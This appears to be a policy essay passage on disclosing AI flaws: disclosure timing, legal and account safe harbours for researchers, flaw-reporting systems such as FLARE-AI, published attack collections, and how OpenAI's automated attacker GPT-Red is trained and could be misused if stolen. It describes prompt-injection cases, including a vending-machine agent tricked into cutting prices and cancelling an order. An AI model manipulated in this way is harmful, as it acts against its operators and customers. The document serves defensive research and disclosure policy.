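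Waiting 90 days to publish is too long for some fixes. A developer can change a filter on its own servers the same day, and may replace the model within three months. OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and had moved on to GPT-5.6 by 9 July. A finding published after 90 days might describe a model that the company no longer tests.

A better arrangement would set different conditions for different parts of a finding. The rules could require the company to state by a fixed date that it had received a serious report and whether the attack still worked. The researcher could describe the general kind of attack once the main developers had time to test for it. The working prompts could stay private until new tests showed that they no longer worked on the affected models. Prompts that obtain help with biological weapons, or that work on an open-weight model whose old copies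 nobody can repair, might have to stay private permanently.

When the prompts are withheld, other developers still learn what to test for, and customers learn that the danger exists. Malicious users learn where to look, which mainly helps those who are already nearly expert. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, so they have to trust the published figures unless an institute like AISI checks the prompts in confidence.

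Companies sometimes publish attacks before a fix is ready. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how its automated attacker tricked an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order. OpenAI had reported the weaknesses, but it published the account while new safeguards were still in testing. Publishing that early poses little risk when the agent runs a vending machine, but it would be a serious concern if the agent ordered medicines.

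### Protecting uninvited researchers

Contracts apply only to people who have signed them. Many people who find weaknesses have no agreement with the company, and its ordinary terms of service may forbid them to look for weaknesses.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest, but withheld most of the details to protect those involved. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. The lost subscriptions soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars.

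Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers chose less sensitive subjects because they feared the consequences, or shared findings only with close contacts. Sharing findings privately may be the worst outcome for everyone except malicious users, because each exchange risks a leak and the company never learns that it has a weakness. The evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues, which they acknowledge left out people who had been deterred from doing the research at all.

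Their paper asked companies for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from being sued if they followed the disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper also argued that the company should not be the sole judge of whether someone had acted in good faith, because it could then withdraw the protection from anyone who embarrassed it.

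The legal promise is of little use to malicious users, since it covers only people who follow the rules, and a court can examine what they did. It also doesn't protect anyone from criminal charges. The technical promise is riskier, because a malicious user would benefit from an account that the company had agreed not to suspend.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and give them access under the institution's own keys, which would make the institution responsible for any misuse. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, preferably with an independent reviewer. Advance approval is safer but tends to exclude hobbyists without an institution. Anyone can appeal, and a malicious user would at least lose access during the appeal. Companies could reasonably offer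 both, using advance approval for the most dangerous subjects.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) extended the argument from legal protection to the handling of reports. Cohen and Sherrets write in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that the paper built on a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton. In the same article, HackerOne, which would gain business if AI companies agreed, argued that the methods companies use to manage software vulnerabilities could also work for AI flaws, including those that aren't strictly about security.

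Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), customers that do so agree not to take legal action over good-faith AI research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else sues them.

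The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests one attack on five companies' models needs five promises. The promise is also voluntary, and the companies most hostile to outside research are the least likely to make it. The complaint about good faith still applies to some policies. Anthropic's software policy gave the company "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith, and the published terms of the bug bounty that replaced it use the same words.

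Governments have done less for AI research than for conventional security research. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main American law on computer hacking, according to CyberScoop. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research, but not yet AI safety research. The UK has since gone further on one narrow subject, with a planned legal defence that will cover only authorised testers who test models for child sexual abuse images.

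### Finding someone to tell

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits may still not know where to send a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting systems, or couldn't tell which one applied to their finding.

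Companies add to the confusion by dividing reports among several addresses. Anthropic's public bug bounty, for example, excludes jailbreaks, which go to a separate email address. Forms also differ widely in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. The rest discourage people who fear reprisals, although a company can't easily question or pay an anonymous reporter.

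Eight of the 12 systems have some way of coordinating with other organisations, but recipients don't normally pass reports on, so the finder has to contact each affected company separately. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a day or more, and says that many jailbreaks end up on social media instead. Some people would post there for attention anyway, but a simpler form might persuade the rest to report privately.

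The researchers built FLARE-AI to provide one. A person answers at least six questions, chooses recipients from a suggested list and gets a report in a standard format. When the system launched in July 2026, it could send reports directly to only a few organisations. FLARE-AI can't make a company reply, and a company that receives more reports may take longer to answer each one.

A system like this also increases the number of people who see each attack. By the illustrative model's figures, an obscure finding that reaches ten readers at each of a dozen organisations has about a 45% chance of leaking. To reduce that risk, the first message could describe only the kind of attack and the affected models, and ask each organisation to name one person to receive the rest. FLARE-AI lets people create a report without storing it on the system, so the system need not hold a large collection of attacks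 that a thief could steal.

### Publishing everything

Publishing the attacks in full helps the widest range of defenders. Small developers can test their own models, researchers can repeat the experiment, and anyone can check a company's claim to have fixed an attack. But it also gives the prompts to malicious users, including people who couldn't have written them.

Publishing an attack does less harm if someone else is about to find it. GPT-Red discovered a new kind of prompt injection that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, outside researchers found a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in an OpenAI contest to find weaknesses in one of its open-weight models. They described it in a blog post, so OpenAI could not have kept the idea secret by withholding its own findings. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the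 attack first, but outsiders can't easily check this because the work was internal.

Some researchers publish large collections of attacks, such as Tensor Trust, a set of prompt injections from an online game, and the entries to HackAPrompt. These collections help large companies as well as academics. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used Tensor Trust as an outside test of GPT-5.6. They also tested the model on attacks that people had written for a 2025 contest, and found that it resisted all of them, although the automatic grader had wrongly counted one as a success.

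That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the contestants had written their attacks for older models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues warn that a model trained on a limited collection of attacks soon learns to resist the patterns in it but may remain vulnerable to an attacker who changes tactics. A model can therefore do very well on a famous collection without being much harder to break.

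As models improve, an old collection of attacks becomes less useful against the strongest ones, but it may still work against a small company's assistant that runs on an older open-weight model. Before publishing, researchers could test the attacks on widely used models, including older ones, and leave out any that still work. They should also remove any dangerous answers the models gave, since other researchers can study how an attack works without seeing them.

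Sometimes researchers don't need the attacks. To compare GPT-Red with the 2025 contestants, OpenAI removed the contestants' attacks and kept the scenarios, each with a task, a target and a place to insert an attack. OpenAI's IH-Challenge dataset similarly leaves a gap in each conversation for the attacker to fill. Publishing scenarios like these lets other researchers run the same test without giving malicious users a working prompt.

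### Turning contest entries into Shade and Cygnal

Gray Swan uses the same contest entries for two products, the automated attacker Shade and the filter Cygnal, but the risks if they were stolen are very different. A thief could use Shade directly. Cygnal would be much less useful to a malicious user because it only judges whether a request looks harmful. However, an attacker could still test thousands of prompts privately on a stolen copy, then send a real system only the ones that passed.

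Contestants have little say in how their entries are used. A person who enters a contest for a small prize may help build an attacker model that outlasts the contest by years, and one person's contribution is hard to remove from a trained model. Organisers should therefore decide before a contest whether to train an attacker, a filter or both on the entries, and tell contestants which. They could use most entries to train only the filter, and train the attacker only on types of attack it can't already produce.

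### How GPT-Red works

OpenAI has described its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, in more detail. To train it, the company takes an ordinary task, such as answering a question from a set of emails, and chooses a place where an outsider could plausibly have written something. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defending model leak private data. GPT-Red writes an attack, tries it on the defending model and revises it based on the response. Automatic checks reject any attack that alters something a real outsider couldn't reach.

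After each attempt, training adjusts both the attacker and the defender based on how well they did, so each gradually faces a stronger opponent. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often repeated one narrow type of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, which taught it to adapt to its target.

OpenAI then added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6. According to MIT Technology Review, more than 90% of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks had worked on GPT-5, but fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a model trained against GPT-Red is likely to do well against it. Independent testers would have to try their own attacks to show how much safer GPT-5.6 is in general.

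The same caution applies to GPT-Red's 84% success rate on the 2025 contest's scenarios, where human testers managed 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human testers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could try attacks on the target and revise them. Much of GPT-Red's advantage therefore seems to come from trial and error, which a model can do more cheaply than a person. The human figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to how well the best contestants did.

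This suggests that a company has less need of a large contest to collect thousands of variations on known prompt injections, since GPT-Red can produce them without teaching anyone to attack. The company still needs people to think of new kinds of attack. GPT-Red is weaker at attacks that develop over a long conversation or use images, and it has had less training on the kind of jailbreaks that the biology bounty pays for. OpenAI also has GPT-Red produce variations on attacks that people have found. A few inventive testers working with an automated attacker might therefore replace a large crowd, so the company would train fewer people to attack.

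### If someone stole an automated attacker

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red and keeps it separate from the models it sells. The theft of GPT-Red could do more harm than the leak of a single attack prompt. A developer that sees a leaked prompt can block it, but someone who stole GPT-Red could use it to generate another attack after each fix, tailored to a new target and goal, without needing the skill to write one.

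Someone who stole GPT-Red would face some obstacles. It does best when it can try many attacks on its target, and a developer might notice the repeated attempts. During training it sometimes had access to everything the defending model did, while an outsider attacking a commercial product usually sees much less. GPT-Red also began as a copy of GPT-5.5, so running it probably takes expensive hardware. A foreign intelligence agency could overcome these obstacles more easily than a petty fraudster.

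The theft would also add less danger where simpler methods already work. OpenAI had GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 try to steal data from an AI coding agent in ten test scenarios, and the two models made similar progress on the easier ones. GPT-5.5 then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. The extra danger would therefore be greatest for well-protected systems, which are likely to guard something valuable.

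OpenAI's current customers would be among the best protected, because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red. The main victims would probably be people who use older models or those of other developers. OpenAI would not bear most of the harm, so it has less reason to pay for the strictest security than society has to want it.

OpenAI did publish the training method and some sample attacks. One of its researchers, Chris Choquette-Choo, told MIT Technology Review that building a rival attacker from the idea would not be trivial. The team had worked on it for more than a year with enormous computing resources. For now, the method is probably more useful to other large developers than to criminals. That could change as computing gets cheaper, and a company can't withdraw a published method.

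Smaller developers can't afford to build a system like GPT-Red, and they would be among the likely victims if somebody stole it. OpenAI could help them without releasing GPT-Red by running it on their models at their request and giving each developer only the attacks that worked on its own system. A government institute could do the same with similar systems from several companies, although that collection would be a more attractive target for thieves.
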